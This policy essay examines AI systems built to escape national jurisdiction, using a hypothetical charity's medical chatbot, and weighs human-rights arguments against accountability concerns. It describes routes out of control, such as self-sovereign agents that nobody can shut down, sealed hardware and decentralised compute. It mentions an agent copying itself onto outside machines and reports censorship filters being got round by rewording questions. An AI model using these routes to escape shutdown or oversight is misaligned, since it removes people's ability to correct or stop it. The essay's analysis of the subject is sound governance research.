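# Governing AI systems built to evade national jurisdiction for prosocial ends

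## What puts an AI system beyond a government's reach

A jurisdiction-resistant AI system is one that its designers have built so that one or more states cannot enforce their rules on it. For example, a charity in one country might build a chatbot that answers questions about contraception, HIV treatment and the rights of people under arrest, and offer it in the language of a neighbouring country where giving such answers is a crime. The neighbour is the target state, the one whose control the designers want the system to escape. If the charity's own government funds or shelters the project, that government is a sponsor state.

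The idea of putting a service beyond a government's reach is older than AI. Pirate radio stations broadcast from ships, governments paid for stations that transmitted into hostile countries, and volunteers and companies now run networks that carry internet users past national blocks. Supporters of AI systems built for the same purpose want censored or persecuted people to keep a source of help that their rulers cannot switch off. Critics reply that whatever protects a medical chatbot would equally protect one that coaches fraudsters. Features that serve both good and harmful purposes are usually called dual use.

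### Making rules and enforcing them

"Jurisdiction" covers three powers, and different rules govern each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), a standard summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply that law to someone, mostly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, which in practice means arrest, seizure or shutdown. In the chatbot's case, the target state's parliament prescribes when it bans the advice, and a judge adjudicates by convicting the charity's director in her absence. To enforce the judgment, the police would have to arrest her or seize the servers, and both are in another country.

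A state's jurisdiction to prescribe can extend well beyond its borders. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, customary international law requires only a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates, and a substantial effect inside its territory is normally enough. Many states apply their competition law to foreign price-fixing on that basis. Some connections may be too weak, and Ryngaert asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough by itself to bring a transaction under American law. It would be hard to argue that the connection is too weak when a chatbot is written for the target state's residents in their language. International law also does not rank competing claims, so the charity can face two valid but opposite laws, its own country's protecting what it publishes and the neighbour's forbidding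 it.

China's rules for chatbots follow this model. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. Article 21 lists penalties for providers that break the rules, from warnings up to suspension and criminal liability. For services from outside the mainland, Article 20 adds a remedy that operates within China, where the internet regulator tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures" against the service.

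A government cannot enforce its laws beyond its borders unless another state helps. American investigators working in a foreign country need the acquiescence, consent or help of its authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). Extradition treaties often require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The charity's director has committed no crime at home, so a request to extradite her would probably fail.

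A government can apply its law to foreign services and still struggle to enforce it, as Britain's experience shows. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, applies the Online Safety Act to foreign websites that have British users. Oliver Griffiths (2026), who directs its online safety group, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount imposed. Griffiths wrote that some of the others had deliberately incorporated in places that require little information for company registration. These were hard cases because Ofcom began with small services that are mostly based overseas, and it expects large firms with British assets to pay.

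4chan, an American message board and one of the refusers, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, which dismissed the case. But the court remarked that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes those remarks as a victory in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Byrne also concedes that the United Kingdom has the sovereign right to make its own internet providers block the site, which is more telling coming from a partisan.

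"Evading jurisdiction" therefore nearly always means evading enforcement. The law still applies, and a court may well confirm this. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of UK residents from the web. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data law covered the company, and in December gave Clearview permission to appeal. The tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand, according to the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

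In exceptional cases, the rule itself does not apply to the company. Google scanned the volumes for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it. European copyright law is territorial, so it did not cover the scanning, although Europeans could use the result. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give this example in *AI regulation* and add that governments can close such gaps by extending their laws to conduct abroad. A government that does so still faces the difficulty of enforcing them.

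### Five ways to put the chatbot out of reach

Designers can weaken a target state's enforcement in five main ways. Each leaves the state somebody whom it can still order to act.

The plainest is distance. If the charity keeps its servers, staff and bank account abroad, the target state's police have nobody to arrest. The government can still order domestic internet providers to block the chatbot, and it can order banks and app stores with local offices to drop it. Such firms belong to the chatbot's support chain, the people and companies on which a system depends. The nationality of the host matters as well, because a foreign server gives little protection when a company from the target state runs it. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, as Lancieri and colleagues recount, US companies must hand over data from their servers anywhere in the world when a warrant requires it. *How Sovereign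 Is Sovereign Compute?*, a 2025 review of 775 data centres outside the United States, accordingly considers *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025)

 a question about operators as well as about territory, and discusses the operators as possible enforcers of AI rules.

A chatbot run from servers at sea or in orbit would still have a supervising state, and the government it was built to evade could ask that state to act. A ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. *Computing at Sea* (2026) reports that most countries have yet to test in law how far a coastal state's powers over computing equipment extend within 200 nautical miles of its coast. A satellite remains under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, as JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) explains, and other states' data laws may still apply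 to the data it holds. The companies now planning or building AI computing at sea have motives other than evading jurisdiction, and Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* attributes their projects to the demand for land and power.

Spreading the chatbot over many machines removes the single server that police could seize. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes online marketplaces where people already rent out graphics processors to strangers, with software matching the two sides. The target state can order the owners of machines on its soil to stop, and it can pressure any maintainers of the shared software who live there. Such orders work locally, but the activity may move elsewhere. Hu and Rong cite Bitcoin mining, which moved to more permissive countries after China banned it in 2021.

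The charity can also hide where the chatbot is, or help users hide that they are visiting it. A VPN sends a user's traffic through an encrypted link to a server elsewhere, so the local network cannot see which sites the user visits. The VPN company can see them, however, and a state can give orders to a company with local offices. Tor, a volunteer-run network, passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination's. An onion service is a website that people can reach only through Tor, which hides the site's location as well. If the charity offers the chatbot this way, the target state may not learn which government to complain to. It can still order internet providers to block Tor and VPNs, and it can punish citizens it catches using them.

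Giving the model to users removes the need for a server. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and Hu and Rong mention a small desktop computer running a model with 27 billion parameters. A nurse in the target state who has a copy can use it offline. The state can act against the nurse, shops that sell capable computers and any download site within its reach. It can also order a developer on its territory to stop publishing the model, but nobody, including the charity, can recall copies that people already have. If the model gives a wrong drug dose, the error remains in each copy until the user downloads a corrected version.

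Finally, the charity can give up its own ability to shut the system down. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A program inside one can hold its own keys and money, and its makers may keep no means of stopping it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can decisively intervene when such a system must be stopped. Their most extreme example is Spore.fun, a platform for self-sovereign agents, which are AI agents that pay for and sustain their own operation without a human operator. The people who launch these agents cannot terminate them. If the charity's chatbot worked this way, the charity could not obey an order to stop it even if it wanted to. The target state could make machine owners on its territory shut their machines down, though copies elsewhere might keep running. It could also press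 chip makers to change future products, but Hu and Rong note that the makers cannot remotely open the sealed environments already in use.

### Six layers and two gaps

Real designs mix these methods. To describe the mixtures, Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers, each of which can range from central control to no central control. The "harness" layer is the software around a model that turns it into a working agent: its standing instructions, tools, memory and safety limits. The table describes the chatbot at each layer.

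| Layer | Chatbot that the target state can control | Chatbot that it can hardly control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A local company's private model | An open-weight model with many copies |
| Training | One local laboratory | Volunteers in many countries |
| Compute | A data centre in the capital | Users' own computers, or rented machines across the world |
| Harness | The company alone sets the instructions and limits | Anyone can copy and change them |
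| Identity | A registered operator with a named director | No traceable person |
| Ownership | One organisation can change it or shut it down | Nobody can override it |

Hu and Rong report that training is becoming less dependent on large, visible clusters of machines. Its long dependence on them may make training look like the easiest layer for a state to control. The company Prime Intellect used computers across the world to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and another project, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the public internet. The charity needs neither technique, because once somebody has published a capable open-weight model, the charity can download it and write a harness for it.

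The chatbot as the charity first built it falls between the two columns. It might use an open-weight model on foreign servers, with a named director and a working off switch. The target state cannot shut it down, but the charity's own government could do so quickly. As long as that government tolerates the project, users only need the chatbot to resist the target state, which is much easier than resisting every state.

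Hu and Rong study systems that resist every state and identify two ways control over them can fail. An accountability gap exists when nobody can identify who is responsible for a system. An anonymous volunteer who runs the chatbot from one rented server creates this gap, although the hosting company could still switch the server off. An incapacitation gap exists when a responsible person is known but can no longer change or stop the system. The charity's director creates this gap by publishing the model for download under her own name. Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring cryptocurrency payments that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder to prison.

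Either gap, they argue, defeats any governance that works by addressing rules to a responsible person. They also hold that no layer has to be fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation adds up across the layers. That second claim is in tension with Hu and Rong's observation in *Sovereign Agents* that an agent remains vulnerable to failure at any layer. For example, Truth Terminal, an AI agent that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, depended on a social media account that the platform could have suspended.

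The chatbot has a similar weak point in the cables and internet providers between the user and the system, which the six layers leave out. *Sovereign Agents* includes these among its own layers and notes that they fall under national jurisdiction. China's Article 20 and a British blocking order would also take effect there. A copy on the nurse's computer avoids the problem, but a chatbot on distant machines does not, no matter how few people can override it. Hu and Rong also accept that governments can still address the people who supply the underlying technology, such as the makers of sealed processors and the maintainers of blockchains, the shared ledgers on which many of these agents rely.

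### Public purpose, profit and accident

A company might put a chatbot in the same legal position for profit, for example by moving a medical chatbot to a country with lax health rules while still selling subscriptions to patients in the country it left. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri and colleagues define the evasion involved as moving an activity to a less strict jurisdiction while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. They find it fairly rare, partly because firms expect governments to respond by extending their laws abroad. The patients' government can also cut off the firm's revenue by ordering its banks to refuse the payments. A charity that offers its chatbot for free has no such income to lose, though it may depend on donors and hosts.

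Other systems end up out of reach without anyone planning it. Hu and Rong explain that companies unable to match the leading laboratories' computing budgets release open-weight models to attract developers. Within days, other people adapt and redistribute the models, and the company can no longer recall them. An agent that copied itself onto outside machines because of a fault in its controls would be another unplanned case. Enforcement may be as hard in these cases as with the charity's chatbot, but neither is jurisdiction-resistant by design, and neither has a public purpose to weigh against the harm.

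Supporters call the purpose of a system like the charity's "prosocial". In psychology, an act is prosocial when a person does it voluntarily to benefit others. Applied to the chatbot, the word means that its makers built it to help its users rather than to make a profit or serve a government. To back this up, supporters might point to the users, who seek the answers out, to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers", or to results such as fewer infections. One of these grounds can hold while another fails, as when people eagerly consult a chatbot that gives them bad medical advice.

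The target state can also claim a prosocial purpose. The Chinese measures list the "societal public interest" among their aims and forbid endangering other people's physical and psychological well-being. A government that bans the charity's chatbot could say that it is protecting patients from unqualified advice. The same dispute arises in democracies. Griffiths describes Ofcom's early targets as smaller services that present specific risks of harm to British users, while Byrne, who represents one of the sites that refused to comply, describes Ofcom's orders as foreign censorship of Americans.

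## The case for AI that a censor cannot shut off

The strongest case for jurisdiction-resistant AI starts from the rights of its users, which do not depend on whether its makers have good motives. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* programme, which funds AI tools for dissidents, makes much of this case, and researchers who study censorship supply evidence for it. Put together, the argument has five premises:

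1. Everyone has a right to seek and receive information across borders, and a government may restrict it only as far as a few legitimate purposes require.
2. Some governments go far beyond those limits, and they now control what chatbots tell people as well as which websites people can open.
3. People under those governments need AI that neither the government nor a foreign company can take away.
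4. The help that such AI gives outweighs the harm that other people will do with it.
5. When a law unjustly denies people what they have a right to, others may help them evade it, in secret if necessary.

If all five premises hold, a charity or a group of volunteers may build an AI system that a censoring government cannot switch off. This conclusion applies only to the governments that premise 2 describes, so it is not a general permission to escape the law.

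### A right "regardless of frontiers"

Unlike the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, is a treaty. Its own Article 19 binds the states that join to protect the same freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. Answers from a medical chatbot fit that wording easily. The right belongs to the reader as well as the speaker, so it matters little that a machine wrote the text.

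Article 19 also allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that restrictions must be proportionate and that general bans on a website or information system normally don't meet these conditions. A target state could therefore demand that the charity correct a dangerous drug dose, but it would find it much harder to justify blocking the whole chatbot over some answers that criticise the government.

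The premise is sound, but it proves less than supporters sometimes assume. Iran and Russia have joined the Covenant, but China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it, so against China the argument has to rest on a moral right or on the Universal Declaration. States may also suspend Article 19 during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. Finally, users hold the right against their own government. It does not by itself authorise a foreign charity to break that government's laws, so the argument needs its fifth premise.

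Article 19 protects information, but an AI agent can do more than inform. Supporters have to appeal to other rights, such as freedom of assembly and association, to defend an agent that moves money for its user or organises a march.

### Blackouts and filtered chatbots

Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores countries on internet freedom every year. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), the main essay of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, reports a sixteenth consecutive year of decline. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries for this edition, but the 38 still hold about 71 per cent of the world's internet users, Vesteinsson said at the launch event (transcribed in Hendrix 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*).

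Iran's score fell furthest. In January 2026 the authorities killed thousands of people while suppressing protests, and shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days. In February, after the United States and Israel attacked the country, the authorities began a second shutdown that kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days, the longest national blackout in the project's history. Vesteinsson writes that by May telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which reached the global internet, at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance. Wider access began to return on 26 May. *The Illusion of Reconnection* (Filter.Watch, 2026) describes the recovery as gradual and uneven, and argues that Iran may be moving to a hybrid form of shutdown instead of reopening fully.

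Article 19 allows a government at war to invoke national security. But the January shutdown came during protests, before the war. It is also hard to see how cutting off almost everyone for 88 days could be proportionate. Vesteinsson said at the launch that such shutdowns left people unable to check on their families or reach life-saving medical information.

The charity's chatbot would serve that need, but most ways of building it would have failed in Iran. People without a connection cannot use a chatbot on foreign servers, however well those servers are hidden. The authorities also jammed Starlink's satellite signals. A model downloaded before February would have kept working, but it would have had no information about where missiles were falling that day. The blackout therefore supports spreading open-weight models widely much more than it supports onion services or self-sovereign agents,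 because those need a network.

In China, companies filter their own chatbots. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested five popular services in March 2025. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They asked every service each question five times in each of three written forms: English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to compare what a company's server sent with what appeared on the screen. The table counts the questions that a service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

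| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 78% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 49% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 37% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 26% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6% |

The companies use filters that are separate from the model. All five services can block a question on arrival or an answer while the model is writing it, and three can also block after a web search returns results. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. Blocks on questions were very consistent. Four services always refused to discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in both Chinese scripts. Blocks on answers were erratic, and only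 29 of the 349 questions that triggered one did so in every run.

These percentages do not show how often an ordinary user is blocked, for example when asking about HIV treatment, because the experts chose the questions for their sensitivity. Doubao's low figure may also understate its censorship, since Ablove and colleagues did not count refusals that a model learns in training. The companies have updated their services since then. The researchers got round every filter by rewording the questions, but a user in China takes a risk by trying, because Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number and mainland numbers are tied to identity cards.

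The filters also apply abroad. The researchers found the same consistent blocking when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. All five services also blocked more questions in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in English. A Chinese speaker in Taipei can at least switch to another company's chatbot.

### Foreign models and the companies that withhold them

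Switching is harder for someone in Shanghai. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, officially supports users in mainland China. Relay services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", obtain access abroad and resell it in China. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security used *AI Transfer Stations* to warn the public about these services. It acknowledged that relays let users get around limits on network access and cross-border data, and focused on leaks and the resale of users' data. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

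The Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), reported that police in Shanghai held one relay operator for 37 days on suspicion of illegally obtaining access to models. The operator is now on bail and expects to be convicted. Other relays closed, and wholesale suppliers began asking resellers for a government registration. But ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that most small unregistered relays go unpunished, although they are illegal. In October, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and similar products, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

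The action against relays is weaker evidence of censorship than it first appears. The Shanghai operator's alleged offence was how he obtained access, and some relays endanger their customers. 中国新闻周刊 cites a research group that examined more than 400 relays and found nine that injected malicious code and one that broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. Jiang describes the customers as developers who want American models for their coding ability. Still, people looking for banned information use the same relays and lose that access when the relays close.

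A clearer case came a year earlier, when China's internet regulator had Apple remove Maple AI, an encrypted chatbot, from its Chinese app store, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025). The regulator said it was concerned about the app's potential to sway public opinion and its "capacity for social mobilization", which comes close to admitting that private conversation was the problem. Russia may go further, since officials there proposed laws in April 2026 that could block foreign models unless the companies run them on state-controlled infrastructure, according to *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (2026).

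American companies shut out many of the same people. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic bans accounts it suspects people in China control. In *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Chang (2026) writes that the company stepped up detection this summer after reports that firms including Ant Group and ByteDance had worked around its rules. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a self-described Chinese citizen calls the relays a "lifeline" because Anthropic has cracked down on VPN users. Governments can also make companies withdraw. In *America Should Out-Open China*, the American cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center says Washington's export controls on Anthropic give foreign businesses a reason to distrust models that somebody else can switch off.

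The third premise is therefore partly true. People in China do need access that a company cannot revoke, and a charity could not promise that if its chatbot only passed questions on to Claude. But a downloaded model already meets that need, and its user can still stop it.

### What the Human Rights Foundation wants from open models

The Human Rights Foundation describes its programme as the world's first to support open-source, privacy-protecting AI for dissidents. It also investigates how governments use AI for repression. Alex Gladstein, the foundation's chief strategy officer, argues in its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) that rulers already have investigators, design agencies and public relations firms, while dissidents usually have none. An AI agent can do some of that work for a small group with little money. The foundation has held an "Agent Camp" to teach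 activists how to use agents for this.

Gladstein wants open models because a company that runs a model can read its users' messages, censor them or close their accounts, by choice or because a state forces it to. An activist who holds a copy of an open-weight model avoids all of this. For models too large for a laptop, the foundation's app can keep conversations private in a trusted execution environment on a rented machine.

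The Human Rights Foundation's grants show the same priorities. *HRF's AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026) lists a developer who compresses large open models to fit ordinary devices, and a project that analyses political prisoners' case files inside sealed hardware. Another grantee sells AI help by the task to East Africans who lack credit cards. The foundation also funds the China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House database of more than 14,000 cases of dissent, so the two organisations' accounts of the need for such tools are not fully independent.

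None of the ten projects is a self-sovereign agent. The closest is a code library that helps agents make payments and communicate without centralised services. The foundation mostly wants privacy and access that nobody can revoke, and an activist can have both while keeping the ability to turn the system off.

An activist who wants the most capable open model will often have to rent machines to run it, and so will depend on a host again. Gladstein writes that the latest open-weight models are all an activist needs, but the Human Rights Foundation concedes in its own toolkit that personal devices cannot run models as intelligent as the best commercial ones. It also tells users that agents "are not privacy tools" and should receive no sensitive information.

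Many of the best open models also come from China. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #12* welcomed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which performs nearly as well as leading American models, but warned that it could spread Chinese censorship abroad. Ablove and colleagues note that open versions of Chinese models lack the companies' external filters. But refusals and slanted answers from training can remain in a downloaded copy, and a user who does not already know the history may not notice them. This is why supporters also want democracies to produce open models. Human Rights Foundation staff praised a letter in which more than 130 technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open models, and Coin Center asks for "the radio-free Europe of LLMs", a reference to the American-funded station that broadcast into the Soviet bloc.

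### The criminals who use the same tools

Coin Center accepts that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents. It argues that because people are fallible, concentrated power is more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates. It also argues that the law should punish bad conduct instead of giving governments or companies prior control over everyone's tools.

The defence works best where the police can still find the criminal. A fraudster who uses an open-weight model on a laptop leaves victims, bank transfers and perhaps accomplices, so punishment after the event remains possible. If an agent with no identifiable operator commits the fraud, there may be nobody to punish, and then Coin Center's alternative to prior control would not work. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms is a question of fact, and the measured effects of earlier ways around censorship are better evidence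 than a general distrust of power.

### Breaking an unjust law in secret

Even when a government violates its citizens' rights, a foreign charity needs to justify breaking that government's law. People usually owe obedience to a law because they share in its benefits, had a say in making it or belong to the community that lives under it. The charity has none of these ties to the target state. It does have a reason to respect another people's self-government, but that reason is weak where the people had no real say in the law. The reason is stronger in a democracy such as Britain, where voters who dislike the Online Safety Act can elect a parliament to repeal it.

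Some laws also look unjust because of their structure. Martin Luther King Jr., in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), called a law unjust when a powerful group imposes it on others without binding itself. Iran's tiered internet fits this description because a privileged few kept the connections that everyone else lost. A ban on telling patients how to treat HIV may cause deaths, so evading it resembles a rescue. The nurse who keeps a copy of the chatbot bears most of the risk, so the charity should at least make sure she understands that risk.

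John Rawls set out the best-known conditions for breaking the law on principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. By acting openly and accepting the penalty, protesters show the majority that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. The director could publish the chatbot under her own name, but she would not be accepting the penalty, because her country would refuse to extradite her. She is also doing more to help people get around the ban than to persuade anyone to repeal it.

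She may still be justified even if she fails this test. Rawls designed it for a nearly just society, where an appeal to shared principles can move the majority, and he thought other kinds of resistance were sometimes justified. He called covert disobedience on grounds of conscience "conscientious evasion", and gave the example of people who secretly broke fugitive slave laws. A hidden medical chatbot is closer to their case than to a protest march. But Rawls said little about when such evasion is right.

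In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that the duties people cite as reasons to obey the law, including the duty to help others in danger, can also require them to resist injustice. In her view, resistance may sometimes be covert or anonymous, and resisters may try to escape punishment, even in a broadly legitimate state. People who shelter migrants from deportation would defeat their own purpose by announcing it, and so would volunteers who run the chatbot anonymously. But Delmas expects resisters to respect other people's interests, including their lives and bodily safety.

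That condition is hard to meet with a system that nobody can stop. Someone who shelters migrants can turn away a guest who threatens the others, but the makers of a self-sovereign agent cannot stop it once they have launched it, even if it harms strangers. Delmas gives them a good argument for hiding from an unjust police force, but not for giving up the ability to prevent harm.

Supporters can reply that an off switch is itself a danger. If the director can shut the chatbot down, the target state can threaten her relatives until she does. Gladstein makes a similar argument about privacy, writing that the Human Rights Foundation wants to make it impossible for its tools to betray activists, rather than assume they won't. People who smuggled banned books also released something they could not recall, and few would say that this made the smuggling wrong.

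This reply seems right for the copy on the nurse's computer. She decides when to consult it and can delete it, and the director still answers to the courts of her own country for what she published. The comparison with a book fails for an agent that keeps earning money and dealing with strangers after everyone responsible has lost control of it. The threat to the director's relatives is a reason for her not to hold the off switch, but she could give it to trustees in several countries whom the target state cannot pressure.

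## The case against AI that no government can stop

The main objection to jurisdiction-resistant AI is that nobody can shut it down even when there is good reason to. Trustees who held the chatbot's off switch would have to decide which orders to obey. They would presumably refuse an official who wanted it closed for criticising the government, and comply with a court that found it was recommending lethal doses. If the charity builds a system that nobody can stop, both orders fail. Critics can add that such systems leave injured people without a remedy, undermine international limits on dangerous AI and make their builders' mistakes impossible to fix.

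### The censor's order and the court's order

Written out in full, the objection has five premises:

1. An AI system escapes a state's orders by technical means, such as having no single server to seize or no key that anyone could hand over.
2. Those means work equally well against just and unjust orders.
3. They also work equally well against every state. (Most defenders reject this premise.)
4. Some orders to stop an AI system are just, and people come to serious harm when those orders fail.
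5. Nobody should build a system that defeats such orders, even to help people whom a censor has silenced. (A few defenders reject this one too.)

If all five hold, nobody should build a jurisdiction-resistant AI system, however good its purpose.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. A court's order differs from a censor's largely in the process behind it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to respect the law, traces the legitimacy of legal rules to public lawmaking, officials who give reasons and institutions that settle disputes, "at least in democratic societies". A missing key blocks legitimate and illegitimate orders alike. Unlike a lock, an AI agent could in principle read an order and work out whether it came from a fair court, but the outcome would then depend on how well the agent judged.

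Premise 3 does not hold for the charity's original design, which resists orders from the target state but not from a judge in the charity's home country. Whether the design resists an order depends on which state issued it, not on whether the order is just. A self-sovereign agent does not distinguish even between states, because no court can stop it. A published open-weight model is closer to the agent than to the charity's design, because no judge can recall the copies.

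Critics of the one-state design point out that even repressive states have courts that handle ordinary negligence. One of these courts might fairly conclude that the chatbot's advice killed a patient, and the charity's design would defeat that court's order as well as the censor's. The director could promise to comply with such judgments and publish her reasons for refusing others. She would then be deciding which judgments against her own charity to obey, which is uncomfortable, but her own country's courts could overrule her.

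A harder problem for defenders is that a new government in the friendly state might close the chatbot to improve relations with the neighbour. The charity could reduce this risk by running servers in several democracies, but each additional country would make the chatbot harder for any court to correct, because a just order from one would fail unless the others cooperated.

Defenders who reject premise 5 point to the harms that states commit. Iran's authorities killed thousands of people in one month, and no chatbot has done anything comparable. If unstoppable AI saved enough people from such governments, it might be acceptable for some court orders to fail. But this argument needs evidence that the AI would save them, because a system that a government can't control may still not protect anyone from that government's police.

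### Who pays when the chatbot is wrong

The Covenant that protects access to information also requires states, in Article 2, to provide an effective remedy to people whose rights have been violated. A patient harmed by the advice may want compensation, a correction or an order that stops it. All of these require a person or organisation that can pay or act.

The working paper *Law-Following AI* (2025) uses a hypothetical American prison to show how replacing an official with an AI agent can leave a victim without a legal remedy. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to withhold it. He can sue her under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the statute does not apply to the agent because it is not a "person". The state is immune,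 and the medical staff acted in good faith on a false instruction. The prisoner has nobody to sue, even though everyone involved is within the court's jurisdiction.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent that its makers no longer control may produce offspring and alter its own parameters until its behaviour differs greatly from the original design, which makes it harder to trace harm to a particular person. Punishing the agent instead would achieve little. In *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study with people who work on AI, an engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

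People outside the target state can also lose a legal remedy. If a patient in Britain follows bad advice from a self-sovereign version of the chatbot, she can go to an independent court, but its orders would not stop the agent or give her anyone to sue. She loses that protection even though her own government had not abused it and the designers were trying to evade a different government.

If no government can stop an AI system, voters also lose the ability to respond to new harms from it by passing a law. Toma (2025), in *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, argues that a people should be able to govern the foreign-built systems that shape its public life, even when nobody abroad intends to interfere. One of Toma's examples is TikTok in Kenya before the 2022 elections, where Mozilla researchers found more than 130 videos containing hate speech and other inflammatory content, with over 4 million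 views in total. Toma proposes disclosure, independent audits and impact assessments. Developers, hosts and deployers would be responsible for these, so the proposals would not cover a system that has no developer, host or deployer.

The argument is much weaker where the people do not govern. Toma's test is whether a foreign system restricts a state's ability to shape its own civic sphere. The charity's chatbot plainly does, so it would count as an infringement, even though the target state's rulers took control of public debate away from the people whose self-government Toma wants to protect. Toma does warn that blanket bans and "algorithmic firewalls" would fracture the internet without solving the problem.

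Defenders can also reply that a one-state design keeps a remedy available, since a patient in the target state could sue the charity in the charity's own country. Few would, because the case would be expensive and bringing it would mean admitting to using a banned chatbot. The charity could respond by setting up a compensation fund that accepts confidential claims. The target state's courts may also offer nothing to people the state has harmed, so a citizen there gives up less than the patient in Britain. This supports putting a chatbot beyond the reach of one bad government, but not of all governments.

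### Havens and international limits

If most governments agreed to restrict a dangerous kind of AI, anyone who wanted to build it would look for a place where the restriction did not apply. In *Offshore*, an essay for the security-law publication Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that this search will resemble money laundering. An oligarch can hide looted money by having a trust in Liechtenstein own a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a flat in Miami. A firm that wanted to swing a neighbouring country's election with AI-written falsehoods could similarly use a holding company in Bermuda, a model licensed from Ireland and a data centre leased in Brazil, and send the profits to Guernsey.

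Nussbaum also compares AI to shipping. Many large ships fly the flags of Panama or Liberia because those countries have looser rules for shipowners. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can avoid strict rules for something as big and easy to track as a ship, avoiding them for software should be easier. The essay's remedies come from the fight against dirty money: large technology companies that police their customers as banks do, international task forces, whistleblowers and journalists. Nussbaum admits that these remedies "may not work very well".

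Havens last because their host countries profit from them. According to Lancieri and colleagues, companies share part of what they save with the host country through jobs, wages and exports, while other countries bear the costs. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

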